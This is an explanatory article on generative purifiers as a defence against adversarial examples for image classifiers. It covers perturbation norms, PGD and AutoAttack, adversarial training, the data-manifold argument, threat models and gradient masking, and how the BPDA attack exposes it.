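# Latent-space generative purification as a defence against adversarial examples

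## Adversarial examples and the idea of a generative purifier

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. The best-studied case is a photograph with a faint pattern added to its pixels. The photograph looks the same to a person, but an image classifier, a neural network that assigns images labels such as "bus" or "ostrich", gives it a different label.

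One defence against adversarial examples is a generative purifier, a second model trained on clean pictures that redraws every picture before it reaches the classifier. The redrawing is meant to remove the adversarial pattern. Latent-space purifiers compress the picture into a short list of numbers and rebuild it from that list.

### Perturbations and budgets

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues coined the term "adversarial examples". They searched for the smallest change to an image that would produce a chosen wrong label, and they found a nearly invisible one for every image they tried. A network still classified 51% of handwritten digits correctly after random noise had made them hardly readable, but it classified none correctly after adversarial changes about a sixteenth of that size. Many of the altered images also fooled other networks,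 including some trained on different data.

Let f be the classifier, x an image that f correctly labels as y, and δ (delta) a perturbation, which is an array of small numbers to add to the pixel values of x. Then x + δ is an adversarial example for f if f(x + δ) ≠ y, the size of δ is at most ε (epsilon), and x + δ is still a valid image, with every value between 0 and 1. The number ε is called the perturbation budget. Croce and Hein (2020) use essentially the same definition in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*.

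The size of δ depends on how it is measured, usually with an Lp norm. For p ≥ 1, the norm is found by raising each absolute change to the power p, adding the results and taking the p-th root. The table gives four norms for two alterations of a 32×32-pixel colour image, which has 3,072 values (red, green and blue for each pixel).

| Norm | What it measures | Every value shifted by 8/255 | One black pixel turned white |
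|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | largest change to any single value | 0.031 | 1 |
| L2 | straight-line distance between the two images | 1.74 | 1.73 |
| L1 | sum of all the changes | 96.4 | 3 |
| L0 | number of pixels changed | 1,024 | 1 |

The two alterations are nearly the same size in L2 but differ greatly in every other norm, so a robustness figure means little unless the norm is stated. Carlini and Wagner (2016) concede in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* that none of these norms matches human perception exactly. The budget is a rough stand-in for the requirement that a person would still give the same label.

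The most common perturbation budget is 8/255 in L∞. Ordinary image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so this budget lets the attacker raise or lower each value by up to 8. A red value of 100 could end up anywhere from 92 to 108. A change of 8 is only about 3% of the range, but the attacker can change every value of every pixel at once.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argues that a 3% change can be enough to fool a network because small changes to many inputs add up. A unit in a network multiplies each of its n inputs by a weight and sums the products. If the attacker raises each input by ε where its weight is positive and lowers it by ε where its weight is negative, the sum rises by ε × m × n, where m is the average absolute value of the weights. With 3,072 inputs, an m of 0.01 and an ε of 8/255, the sum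 rises by almost 1. Random noise of the same size raises some products and lowers others, so most of its effect cancels out.

### How an attacker finds the perturbation

Training a network means computing how its error, the loss, would change with each weight, and then nudging the weights to reduce it. A gradient attack uses the same machinery on the pixels, to increase the loss. The standard one is projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts from x, or from a random point within the budget, and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel value. It then moves each value a small step α in the direction that raises the loss. Any value that has drifted further than ε from the original goes back to the edge of the budget (this is the projection), and the loop repeats:

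x_next = Project( x_now + α · sign(gradient of the loss at x_now) )

In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) ran this with steps of 2 and a budget of 8 on the 0-to-255 pixel scale. A value of 100 can rise in four steps to 108, where the projection stops it from rising further, while the other values keep changing.

Three other attacks are common in the literature. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow and his co-authors, takes a single step of the full size ε. The Carlini-Wagner attack (C&W) instead searches for the smallest perturbation that produces the wrong label. AutoAttack, by Croce and Hein, needs no tuning and runs four attacks in sequence: two versions of PGD that set their step size automatically, a minimum-perturbation attack called FAB, and Square Attack, which uses no gradients.

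AutoAttack exists because researchers kept overestimating how robust their own defences were. Croce and Hein ran this ensemble of attacks on more than 50 published models, and for all but two they measured lower robustness than the original papers had reported. For 13 models the gap was more than ten percentage points. AutoAttack has since become a ready-made test even outside the study of defences. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), for example, uses it, citing its fixed settings and its mix of attacks.

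### Adversarial training, the main alternative

The obvious remedy is adversarial training, which shows the classifier attacked images while it learns. Mądry and colleagues formulated it as two nested optimisation problems. The inner problem is to find, for each training image, the perturbation within the budget that raises the loss most. The outer problem is to adjust the weights to lower the loss on that perturbed image. In practice, PGD searches for the perturbation.

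Their 2017 results on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, illustrate the trade-off between accuracy on clean images and accuracy under attack. A network with normal training labelled 95.2% of clean test images correctly. After adversarial training at a budget of 8/255, accuracy was 87.3% on clean images and 45.8% under a 20-step PGD attack. Later work improved on these numbers, but the trade-off remains a concern.

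Adversarial training has other drawbacks. Running seven steps of PGD on every training image adds seven gradient computations to the one that updates the weights, so training takes about eight times the work. The protection also tends to be specific to the attack used in training. Mądry's team found that networks trained at this budget on one-step FGSM examples had no robustness against PGD. Finally, the defence requires retraining the classifier, which rules it out for anyone who has only a finished model. *AMRM-Pure* (Dou, Gao and colleagues, 2026) still introduces adversarial training as the state of the art, though it reports that its own purifier does better.

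### Generative models in brief

A purifier changes the input image and leaves the classifier unchanged. To do this, it needs a model that has learned what clean images look like. Generative models learn the distribution of their training data well enough to produce new samples from it. Five families of generative models are relevant to purification.

An autoencoder consists of an encoder network, which turns the input into a short code, and a decoder network, which rebuilds the input from that code. *Generative Models for Security*, a survey by Bauer and Bindschaedler (2021), explains that the codes lie in a latent space, which usually has far fewer dimensions than the image, so the encoder has to discard some information.

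A variational autoencoder (VAE) encodes each picture as a small cloud of possible codes, and training keeps these clouds close to one standard bell-shaped distribution. Nearby codes then decode to similar pictures, though these are often blurry.

A vector-quantised autoencoder rounds each code vector to the nearest entry in a finite list, the codebook, so its decoder receives only combinations of those entries.

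A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains a generator, which turns random codes into pictures, against a discriminator, which learns to tell those pictures from real ones. The basic design has no encoder, so a purifier built on a GAN needs another way to find the code for a given picture.

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from a picture in many small steps, and can generate a new picture by starting from pure noise. In *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022) used this process to build DiffPure, a purifier that adds a moderate amount of noise to the suspect picture and then removes the noise and the perturbation together. DiffPure works directly on pixels instead of a compact code, so it is more an alternative to latent-space purifiers than one of them.

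### One image through the defended system

The undefended system computes f(x), where f is the classifier and x is the image. The defended system computes f(g(x)), where g is the purifier, so the classifier receives only the reconstructed image.

In *Pre-trained Multiple Latent Variable Generative Models are good defenders against Adversarial Attacks*, Serez, Cristani and colleagues (2024) built a purifier whose stages are easy to observe. Suppose f classifies photographs of cars by type, and an attacker has perturbed one so that f misclassifies it.

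The encoder first turns the photograph into several codes, up to 24, ordered from coarse to fine. The early codes determine the picture's overall shape, and the late ones determine its details. An attacker with a small budget can only alter fine detail, so most of the perturbation should end up in the late codes. The purifier therefore keeps the early codes and replaces the late ones, wholly or in part, with random draws from the distribution the generator learned on clean pictures. The decoder then builds a new photograph from the combined codes, and the unmodified classifier f labels it.

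The new photograph may show a car of the same type in another colour or against another background. The purifier has then changed the picture far more than the attacker did, which is acceptable as long as the type of car is preserved. A plain autoencoder discards detail less visibly, when the encoder compresses the picture into a short code. Both methods rely on the decoder, which should produce pictures near the set of natural images because it learned only from clean ones, though this may not always hold.

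The purifier g must therefore remove whatever in x + δ fools f and keep whatever f needs to recognise x. Either requirement is easy to meet alone. Returning the input unchanged meets only the second, and returning the same grey square for every input meets only the first. A useful purifier lies between these extremes, and the designer has to choose where. *Keep It Real* (Räber, Aczel and colleagues, 2025), which uses learned image-compression models as purifiers, reports that too little distortion leaves the adversarial noise in and too much loses the image's content. Nie and colleagues faced the same choice in DiffPure when setting the amount of noise to add.

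Both requirements concern the classifier f, not human perception. A reconstruction can look fine to a person but contain compression artefacts that were absent from f's training data, so the purifier itself can cause an error. The composition f(g(x)) is also a function from images to labels, and an attacker who knows the purifier g can search for a perturbation that survives it.

### What model-agnostic promises

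A purifier is model-agnostic if it works in front of any classifier for the same kind of data, without retraining that classifier. *Fragile by Design* (2025) contrasts adversarial training, which retrains or modifies the target model, with purification, which works with any downstream architecture. The owner of a classifier can therefore protect a model that somebody else trained, or switch to a newer classifier and keep the purifier. The purifier is also trained without attacked images, so it has no particular attack to overfit to.

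A purifier can be placed in front of different classifiers, but how well it protects them can vary. Räber and colleagues put one compression model, CRDR, in front of two standard classifiers for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Under the strongest attack they had for each, at 8/255, the system kept 21.2% accuracy with a ResNet-50 (a convolutional network) and 14.9% with a vision transformer. They also put CRDR in front of eleven already robust classifiers from the top of RobustBench, a public ranking, and accuracy fell for all eleven.

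### Clean and robust accuracy

Clean accuracy and robust accuracy summarise how well a defended system performs. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the whole system, including the purifier, labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it labels correctly after a stated attack with a stated budget has been applied to every image. *Purify Once, Edit Freely* (2026) reports both measures for its purifiers, but calls clean accuracy "standard accuracy".

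In a hypothetical test on 1,000 images, the bare classifier labels 950 correctly, but PGD at 8/255 finds a working perturbation for every one of them, so clean accuracy is 95% and robust accuracy is 0%. With a purifier in front, the system labels 880 of the clean images correctly. An attack on the whole system succeeds on 400 of those, leaving 480 correct. The purifier therefore lowers clean accuracy by seven percentage points, to 88%, and raises robust accuracy by 48 points, to 48%. Robust accuracy is calculated over all 1,000 images, including the 120 that the system mislabels without an attack. Dividing by 880 instead would inflate it to 55%.

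Robust accuracy is an upper bound because it counts the images on which one particular attack failed, and a better attack may succeed on some of them. The overestimate can be large. On 5,000 ImageNet images, Räber and colleagues measured 62.0% clean accuracy for a classifier with CRDR in front of it. Under a PGD attack at 8/255 with full access to the purifier, accuracy fell to 24.4% when the attack ran for 10 steps and to 6.5% when it ran for 400.

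## Why projecting onto the data manifold should remove a perturbation, and where that fails

The usual argument for purifiers is geometric. Natural images lie on the data manifold, a thin part of the space of all possible images. An adversarial perturbation pushes an image off the manifold, and the purifier brings it back. Nan, Li and colleagues (2025) still describe the typical method this way in *NAPPure*.

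Written out, the argument has five premises:

1. Natural images lie on or near a low-dimensional manifold.
2. Adversarial examples lie off that manifold.
3. The generator range, which is the set of all images the decoder can produce, closely approximates the manifold.
4. The point in the generator range nearest to an attacked image has the image's true class.
5. The classifier labels points in the generator range correctly.

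If the purifier finds the nearest point, premises 4 and 5 alone guarantee the right label. The other three premises are reasons to expect those two to hold.

### Do natural images lie near a low-dimensional manifold?

A manifold has dimension k if k numbers are enough to describe any small move within it. The Earth's surface sits in three-dimensional space but has dimension 2, because latitude and longitude are enough. An image from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, has 28×28 = 784 pixel values, but handwriting varies in far fewer ways, such as slant, size and stroke width.

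Autoencoders give a rough idea of k. In *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021) rebuilt MNIST digits from codes of 16 numbers. They used 128 numbers for CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072 values, and 3,584 for ImageNet images, which have 150,528, though they trained each of these two autoencoders on only two classes. They treat the premise that natural images lie near a low-dimensional manifold as well established, but concede that nobody has an exact description of that manifold.

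### Do adversarial examples lie off the manifold?

In *PixelDefend*, Song, Nowozin and colleagues (2017) tested this with a PixelCNN, a neural density model that goes through an image row by row and predicts the probability of each pixel value from the earlier pixels. The product of these probabilities is the image's likelihood. They trained the PixelCNN on clean CIFAR-10 images, then attacked a separate ResNet classifier with a perturbation budget of 8/255. The attacked images typically had likelihoods several orders of magnitude below those of clean images, even though the PixelCNN was trained without using either the attacks or the ResNet.

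They also turned the likelihood into a statistical test by ranking each new image's likelihood among those of the training images. If only 1% of the training images are less likely than the new one, its p-value is about 0.01. The p-values of clean test images were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as they should be, but those of attacked images were not.

However, random noise at the same budget also lowered the likelihood, and the ResNet still labelled 87% of the noisy images correctly, compared with 0% under an iterative gradient attack. Perturbed images in general have low density, so low density does not explain why some perturbations fool the classifier. Song and colleagues also found that the PixelCNN easily detects changes that lower the likelihood, but not changes that raise it.

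Their purifier, PixelDefend, replaces each pixel value in turn with the most likely value within 16 steps of the original. It has no latent space, but it relies on the same geometric argument. It raised worst-case accuracy from 0% to 46% against attacks on the bare ResNet at 8/255, but lowered clean accuracy from 92% to 85%. When Song and his co-authors attacked the whole system, the gradients vanished during backpropagation through the PixelCNN, and none of the 100 images produced in ten hours of computing fooled the system. They took this as evidence that such adversarial examples are hard to find. Within months, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) undermined that conclusion by reporting an attack that cut accuracy to 9% at essentially the same budget.

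Synthetic data allow a cleaner test, because the researchers know the manifold exactly. In *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) generated images of the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts by shifting, shearing, scaling and rotating them. They attacked a classifier with PGD, then searched for the closest image the generator could produce with the same letter and font. The search almost always led back to the original image. The perturbations were nearly orthogonal to the manifold, so projecting onto it removed almost all of them.

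### The dimpled-manifold account

Shamir and colleagues offer an explanation for this right angle. A classifier is trained only on images near the manifold, so its behaviour elsewhere can vary. In their account, training first pulls the decision boundary, the surface where the predicted class changes, close to the whole manifold. It then bends the boundary into shallow dimples that pass just below the images of one class and just above those of the other. Every image ends up close to the boundary, and the shortest way across it is perpendicular to the manifold. This would also explain why adversarial perturbations look like noise rather than the target class.

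To test this, they split PGD perturbations into a part along the manifold, as estimated by their autoencoders, and a part perpendicular to it. The part along the manifold accounted for only 8% of the perturbation's effect on the classifier's output for MNIST, 4% for CIFAR-10 and 2% for ImageNet. This is encouraging for purification, since removing the perpendicular part would remove nearly all the effect of an attack on the undefended classifier.

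The angles are weaker evidence than they look, because in a high-dimensional space almost any vector is nearly perpendicular to a low-dimensional manifold. The component along the manifold had about 27% of the perturbation's length for MNIST, 18% for CIFAR-10 and 18% for ImageNet, compared with an expected 14%, 20% and 15% or so for random vectors. CIFAR-10 was the only dataset where the attack favoured perpendicular directions more than chance would.

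### Adversarial examples on the manifold

Attackers can also find adversarial examples without leaving the manifold. Stutz and colleagues encoded an image, searched for a small change to its code that would make the classifier wrong, and decoded the result. They used a separate generative model for each class so that the altered image would keep its true class. The search worked on letters, handwritten characters, clothing and faces, though such examples were significantly harder to find than ordinary ones. The changes were meaningful, such as removing the tail of a handwritten 8 or the collar of a pullover. Stutz and colleagues regard these examples as ordinary generalisation errors, and found that training on them improved accuracy on clean test images.

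Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) studied an extreme case in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*. Their data lay on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3, and the task was to classify which sphere a point was on. After training on 50 million points, a network made no errors on 20 million new ones. They then ran PGD but returned the point to its sphere after every step, so the attack never left the manifold. They still found errors, on average only 0.18 away from random starting points on the inner sphere, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

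They also proved a limit that applies to any classifier on this dataset. If it mislabels a fraction μ of the inner sphere, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error is at most roughly

Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n,

where n is the number of dimensions and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With μ = 1% and n = 500, this is 2.33/22.4, or about 0.10. The reason is that most of a high-dimensional sphere's surface lies close to its equator, wherever one places the poles. Even if all the errors sit in one compact cap around a pole, a cap that covers 1% of the surface has to reach almost to the equator, where most of the other points are.

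The spheres do not refute the case for low-dimensional projection, because a sphere in 500 dimensions is 499-dimensional. In fewer than 100 dimensions, the same attack found no errors, though some may have existed. Robustness also has more room to improve on real data than on the spheres. For MNIST, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covered 1% of the digits at an average distance of 6.59. The errors of a real network with a 0.7% error rate were only 1.3 away.

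Robustness is possible even on spheres. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a method that, after training on a modest amount of data from the concentric spheres, makes almost no errors on natural or adversarial inputs. *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) uses a different example, on a 100-dimensional sphere, to show that a classifier becomes quite robust once both classes occupy small regions. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, calls the sphere bound a warning about geometry and says the bound probably does not explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

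The second premise therefore holds for the examples that ordinary attacks find on an undefended classifier, but not for every adversarial example. Once a purifier is in place, an attacker has a reason to look for the exceptions.

### Does the generator range match the manifold?

The generator range can be too small, so that it misses natural images, or too large, so that it includes unnatural ones.

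The first gap was large for the autoencoders in the dimpled-manifold experiments. The average L2 distance between an image and its reconstruction was 2.1 for MNIST, 7.9 for CIFAR-10 and 38.8 for ImageNet. The adversarial perturbations that Shamir and colleagues found with unrestricted PGD were much smaller, at about 1.0, 0.3 and 0.15. On CIFAR-10, clean images were about 26 times further from their reconstructions than from their adversarial versions. Better autoencoders would narrow the gap, but a purifier that moves images this far can easily lose details that the classifier needs.

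Generative models can also assign high likelihoods to images unlike their training data. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained Glow, an invertible network that computes exact likelihoods, on the animals and vehicles of CIFAR-10. They then compared its likelihoods for new CIFAR-10 images and photographs of house numbers from another dataset, SVHN. The CIFAR-10 images averaged 3.46 bits per pixel value and the house numbers only 2.39. Fewer bits mean a higher likelihood, so the model assigned far higher likelihoods to house numbers than to new images of the kind it was trained on. VAEs and PixelCNNs showed the same pattern. A Glow model trained on pictures of clothing likewise assigned higher likelihoods to handwritten digits than to clothing.

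This weakens the density argument behind PixelDefend, which used a PixelCNN. A perturbation may lower an image's likelihood, but an image with high likelihood is not necessarily natural, so raising the likelihood may move the image away from the data. Song and colleagues recognised that, without a tight limit on pixel changes, PixelDefend would turn every input into the same most likely image.

The objection applies less directly to latent-space purifiers. A model assigns a likelihood to each image, whereas the generator range is the set of images the generator can produce. A model can therefore give house numbers a high likelihood even if its decoder reproduces them poorly. Nalisnick and colleagues also left out GANs, because nobody had a reliable way to compute their likelihoods. Still, their result rules out using likelihood alone to check that a reconstruction is close to the data manifold.

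Corrected scores can work better, but some are unstable. *Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative Models* (2021) compares how well several of them separate images of house numbers from CIFAR-10 images, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. One likelihood-ratio score fell from 0.95 to 0.31 when the house-number images became 1.8 times as bright. The paper's own method, ROSE, stayed between 0.81 and 0.97 at all the brightness levels tested.

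### Does the nearest point have the true class?

Suppose x lies exactly in the generator's range and the attacker moves it by at most ε. The nearest point in the range is then at most ε from the attacked image, because x itself is that close. The purified image is therefore at most 2ε from x. Premise 4 holds if the range contains no image of another class within 2ε of x.

Yang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Purification with the Manifold Hypothesis*, extend this reasoning to imperfect autoencoders. Let τ be the largest perturbation of x under which a person would still give the same label, and let κ be the distance between x and its own reconstruction. If κ is at most τ, a suitable purifier can protect x against any perturbation up to

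(τ − κ) / 2.

The proof adds up distances. The attacker moves the image by at most (τ − κ)/2, and the purifier moves it by at most the same amount, to a point that the autoencoder reconstructs with an error of at most κ. The final reconstruction is therefore within τ of x, so a person would still give it the true label. For MNIST, Yang et al. give 85/255 as an example of an L∞ change that human vision tolerates. With a reconstruction error of 25/255, the guarantee would cover perturbations up to 30/255. If κ exceeds τ, there is no guarantee, so the argument depends on how well the autoencoder reconstructs images.

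The letter experiment by Stutz and colleagues does not test this premise, because their search was given the correct letter, whereas a purifier has to search the images of every class. A small perturbation probably leaves few plausible reconstructions, but Nan and colleagues point out that blur, occlusion and distortion can be large in L2 even when a person still recognises the object. Several classes may then contain plausible reconstructions, and the purifier may return one from the wrong class.

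### Is the classifier right on the manifold?

The altered 8 and the collarless pullover are counterexamples to premise 5. Both images come from a decoder and should keep their true class, but the classifier gets them wrong. A purifier that reproduced them perfectly would not correct the error.

The guarantee from Yang and colleagues avoids this problem by assuming a classifier that agrees with human judgement on every image the decoder can produce. Nobody has such a classifier, so they approximate it by training the encoder, the decoder and a classifier together, using the same code to rebuild the image and predict its label. This makes the assumption more plausible, but the purifier is no longer model-agnostic, because it comes with its own classifier.

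A ready-made classifier's accuracy on the generator's range depends on its original training and on how realistic the reconstructions are.

### A flat manifold, worked through

A linear example shows how much projection can achieve when the first four premises hold. Suppose that all natural images lie in a flat subspace with k = 20 dimensions, inside a pixel space with n = 784. The purifier is the projection P, which sends every input to the nearest point in the subspace. P leaves a clean image x unchanged, so for a perturbation δ, P(x + δ) = x + Pδ. Only Pδ, the part of the perturbation inside the subspace, reaches the classifier.

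If δ points in a random direction, its squared length is spread equally, on average, across the 784 dimensions. The projection keeps 20 dimensions, so it keeps about 20/784, or 2.6%, of the squared length. Taking the square root, about 16% of the original length remains. But a perturbation chosen inside the subspace passes through at full length.

A linear classifier computes the score w · x, where w is a list of 784 weights, and predicts the class from the score's sign. Without the purifier, a perturbation δ of L2 size ε can change the score by at most ε|w|, where |w| is the L2 length of w. The attacker achieves this by pointing δ along w. With the purifier, the score changes by w · Pδ, which equals Pw · δ because P is an orthogonal projection. The largest possible change is now ε|Pw|, which the attacker achieves by pointing δ along Pw. That direction lies inside the subspace, so the projection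 leaves the perturbation unchanged.

If w points in a random direction, |Pw| is about 16% of |w|, so the attacker needs about 6.3 times the budget. If w lies in the subspace, |Pw| equals |w| and the purifier gives no protection, because projection removes only the part of a perturbation that lies outside the subspace.

A random w is plausible because gradient descent updates a linear classifier's weights by weighted sums of training images, all of which lie in the subspace. The part of w outside the subspace therefore keeps its random starting value unless something else, such as a penalty on large weights, shrinks it. That part has no effect on clean images, but an attacker can exploit it. Projecting the input onto the subspace removes its effect without reducing clean accuracy.

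The effect of projection also depends on whether the attacker takes the purifier into account. An attacker who ignores it points δ along w, and the score after projection changes by ε|Pw|²/|w|. With the random w, this is 2.6% of the original effect, compared with 16% for an attacker who accounts for the purifier. Testing against an attacker who ignores the purifier would therefore make the defence look about six times stronger than it is.

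Measurements by Shamir and colleagues can be used to check this picture against real networks. They ran PGD a second time, but allowed it to move only along the estimated manifold. In the linear model, this restricted attack has to travel |w|/|Pw| times as far as the unrestricted one. Dividing the full length of the unrestricted perturbations by the length of their component along the manifold gives an estimate of that ratio.

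| Dataset | Extra distance predicted by the linear model | Extra distance measured |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 3.7 times | 3.6 times |
| CIFAR-10 | 5.6 times | 6.2 times |
| ImageNet | 5.5 times | 5.7 times |

The agreement is close, so over these small distances the networks behave much like the linear example. On CIFAR-10, the average L2 distance to an adversarial example rose from about 0.3 to 1.87, but that is only slightly more than the 1.74 that the standard 8/255 budget allows.

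With an L∞ budget of ε, projection can even help the attacker. Suppose the classifier depends on a single pixel, and in natural images 100 other pixels always change with it, each by a tenth as much. The manifold is then a line. Without a purifier, an attacker can change the important pixel by at most ε. With one, the attacker can raise all 101 pixels by ε, and projection onto the line moves the important pixel by 5.5ε, because the projection also uses the other pixels to estimate its value.

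### When the manifold is curved

Real manifolds are probably curved, but close to any one image a smooth manifold is almost flat. The flat space that fits it best there is called the tangent space. In the calculation, the tangent space replaces the fixed subspace, and the gradient of the classifier's output replaces w. Shamir and colleagues estimated the tangent space by slightly changing each number in an image's code, decoding the result and recording how the image changed.

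The tangent space varies between images, so the attacker has to find the useful directions again for each image. An attacker who can compute gradients through the purifier can use them to find these directions.

The flat approximation fails for larger perturbations. Projection onto a curved manifold can lengthen a perturbation in L2, which projection onto a flat subspace never does. On a manifold shaped like a horseshoe, for example, an input halfway between the two arms has a nearest point on each. A tiny push to either side determines which arm the input is projected onto, so the output jumps across the whole gap. If the arms hold different classes, the purifier turns a small change in the input into a change of class.

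Curvature also makes the nearest point harder to find. If the manifold is flat, a single matrix multiplication finds it, but a search through a neural decoder's codes can stop at a local optimum, and an attacker can try to steer it there. The attacker can also search the codes directly for images that lie close together but receive different labels. This approach later defeated Defense-GAN, which purifies images by searching the latent space of a GAN.

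## What the attacker knows, and how a purifier is tested

In the linear example, the purifier looked about six times stronger against an attacker who ignored it than against one who took it into account. Any report of robust accuracy therefore has to describe the attacker.

### Levels of knowledge

An oblivious attack targets the bare classifier f. The attacker may know every weight in f but does not account for the purifier g. In a query attack, the attacker submits images to the whole defended system and sees only the labels or scores it returns. With forward-only access, the attacker can also run g and see the purified image, but cannot compute gradients through g. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of both models, including their gradients. If g uses random numbers, the white-box attacker in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* knows their distribution but not the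 particular draws.

An adaptive attack is designed for the particular defence it faces. Whether an attack is adaptive does not depend on how much the attacker knows, so a query attack can be adaptive too.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) distinguishes attackers with zero, limited and perfect knowledge of a defence, and many papers borrow their threat models from it. Most papers use the terms black-box, grey-box and white-box, but they define the first two differently. For example, *Gradient Similarity* (2018) calls a zero-knowledge attacker, who is unaware that the defence exists, grey-box, while *Resisting Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks using Diverse Decision Boundaries* (2022) calls the same attacker black-box.

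Papers on purifiers also use the term "grey-box" inconsistently. In *MagNet* (Meng, 2017), which purifies images with autoencoders, the grey-box attacker knows everything about the defence except its trained parameters. The grey-box attacker of Räber and colleagues can run the purifier forwards but cannot differentiate it. In *VideoPure* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a diffusion purifier for video, the grey-box attacker knows everything about the classifier and nothing about the purifier. The table shows what these labels mean, along with the "black-box" label in *PuriDefense* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2024), a defence against query attacks.

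| Source | Label | What the attacker has | Equivalent term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meng | black-box | the classifier, but not the defence's parameters | oblivious attack, in practice |
| Räber and colleagues | black-box | the classifier, but no knowledge of the purifier | oblivious attack |
| Jiang and colleagues | black-box | neither model | oblivious attack made on a substitute classifier |
| Guo and colleagues | black-box | outputs of the defended system | query attack |
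| Meng | grey-box | everything except the defence's parameters | none; between oblivious and white-box |
| Räber and colleagues | grey-box | the classifier and the purifier's outputs | forward-only access |
| Jiang and colleagues | grey-box | the classifier, but no knowledge of the purifier | oblivious attack |

Fenaux and Kerschbaum (2024), in *SoK*, argue that threat models are hard to compare because there is a lack of formal work on attacker knowledge. *Obfuscated Gradients* recommends replacing labels such as "white-box" and "black-box" with a list of what the attacker can and cannot see: architecture, weights, training data, random draws and query outputs. It argues that a convincing threat model should give the attacker at least the architecture and training algorithm, and allow queries. It rejects artificial limits on computing time. If an attack takes ten seconds against one defence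 and one second against another, but succeeds equally often, the two defences are equally robust.

### Why an oblivious attack can fail where a white-box attack succeeds

An oblivious attack fails if the purifier g removes the part of the perturbation that fools the classifier f. Such a failure is little evidence that the defence withstands perturbations that g preserves or even enlarges. A white-box attacker searches for these directly by treating f(g(x)) as a single classifier.

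Meng concludes that adversarial examples will exist for the combined classifier as long as it falls short of human judgement. MagNet's accuracy dropped sharply in a white-box test. Hiding the purifier from the attacker can make these examples harder to find, but it does not remove them.

Accuracy can differ greatly between oblivious and white-box attacks. Räber and colleagues put HiFiC, a learned image-compression model, in front of a ResNet-50 and attacked it with ten steps of PGD at 8/255. Clean accuracy was 61.5%. It fell to 56.8% under the oblivious attack and to 6.7% under the white-box attack.

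### Gradient masking and its causes

Even a white-box attack can fail when adversarial examples exist. PGD follows the gradient of the loss, so it fails if the gradient is zero, wrong or mostly noise. The apparent robustness that results is called gradient masking. *Obfuscated Gradients* examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference in 2018 and found that seven relied on masking. Its attacks defeated six of the seven completely and one, Defense-GAN, partly.

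Rounding is a common cause of zero gradients in purifiers. In a quantised purifier, a small enough change to the image usually leaves the choice of codebook entries unchanged, so the output stays the same and the gradient is zero. JPEG compression also involves rounding.

A purifier that fills in part of its latent code with random draws returns a different image each time, so the gradient for one set of draws may point the wrong way for the next.

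The third cause is a long chain of computation, as in a purifier that improves its reconstruction over many steps. Backpropagation multiplies the derivatives of all the steps. Over 100 steps, a gradient that shrinks by 10% at each step falls to about 0.003% of its original size, while one that grows by 10% at each step becomes almost 14,000 times larger.

### A rounding step in one dimension

Suppose an image consists of one pixel with a value between 0 and 1. The classifier f labels it "dark" below 0.48 and "light" above, and the purifier g rounds the value to the nearest tenth. The clean pixel is 0.432, which g rounds to 0.4, so f correctly labels it "dark". The attacker may change the pixel by up to 8/255, or about 0.031, and the loss increases with the value that f receives.

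By the chain rule, the gradient is the slope of the loss at f's input times the slope of g. Let the first slope be 1. The slope of g is 0, because g returns 0.4 for every value between 0.35 and 0.45. The gradient is therefore 0, so PGD started from the clean pixel never moves. An evaluator who relied on PGD would count this pixel as robust.

Now suppose the attacker still runs the real g forwards, but treats its slope as 1 on the backward pass, as if g returned its input unchanged. The product becomes 1, so the attack raises the pixel value. With steps of 0.01, the first step reaches 0.442, which still rounds to 0.4. The second reaches 0.452, which rounds to 0.5, and the system outputs "light".

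The classifier alone would have withstood this attacker, because the full budget only raises the pixel to 0.463. The purifier turned a change of 0.02 into one of 0.1, so it made the system less robust while making plain PGD fail. Trying random values within the budget would have exposed the problem, since about a fifth of them fool the system.

### Approximating the backward pass

The trick in this example is backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which *Obfuscated Gradients* introduced. Each iteration works as follows:

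1. Run the real purifier and the classifier on the current image, and compute the loss.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the purified image. This part is exact, because it involves only the classifier.
3. Pass that gradient back to the input image through a differentiable substitute for the purifier.
4. Use the result to update the image, as in PGD.

The simplest substitute is the identity function, which returns its input unchanged. The approximation is then

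∇f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f(u), evaluated at u = g(x).

The attacker computes the classifier's gradient at the purified image g(x) and applies it to the original image x. This is reasonable if g(x) is close to x. Each step is slightly wrong, so BPDA often needs more steps. The attacker also has to keep the real purifier in the forward pass. Using a substitute in both the forward and backward passes was completely ineffective against PixelDefend.

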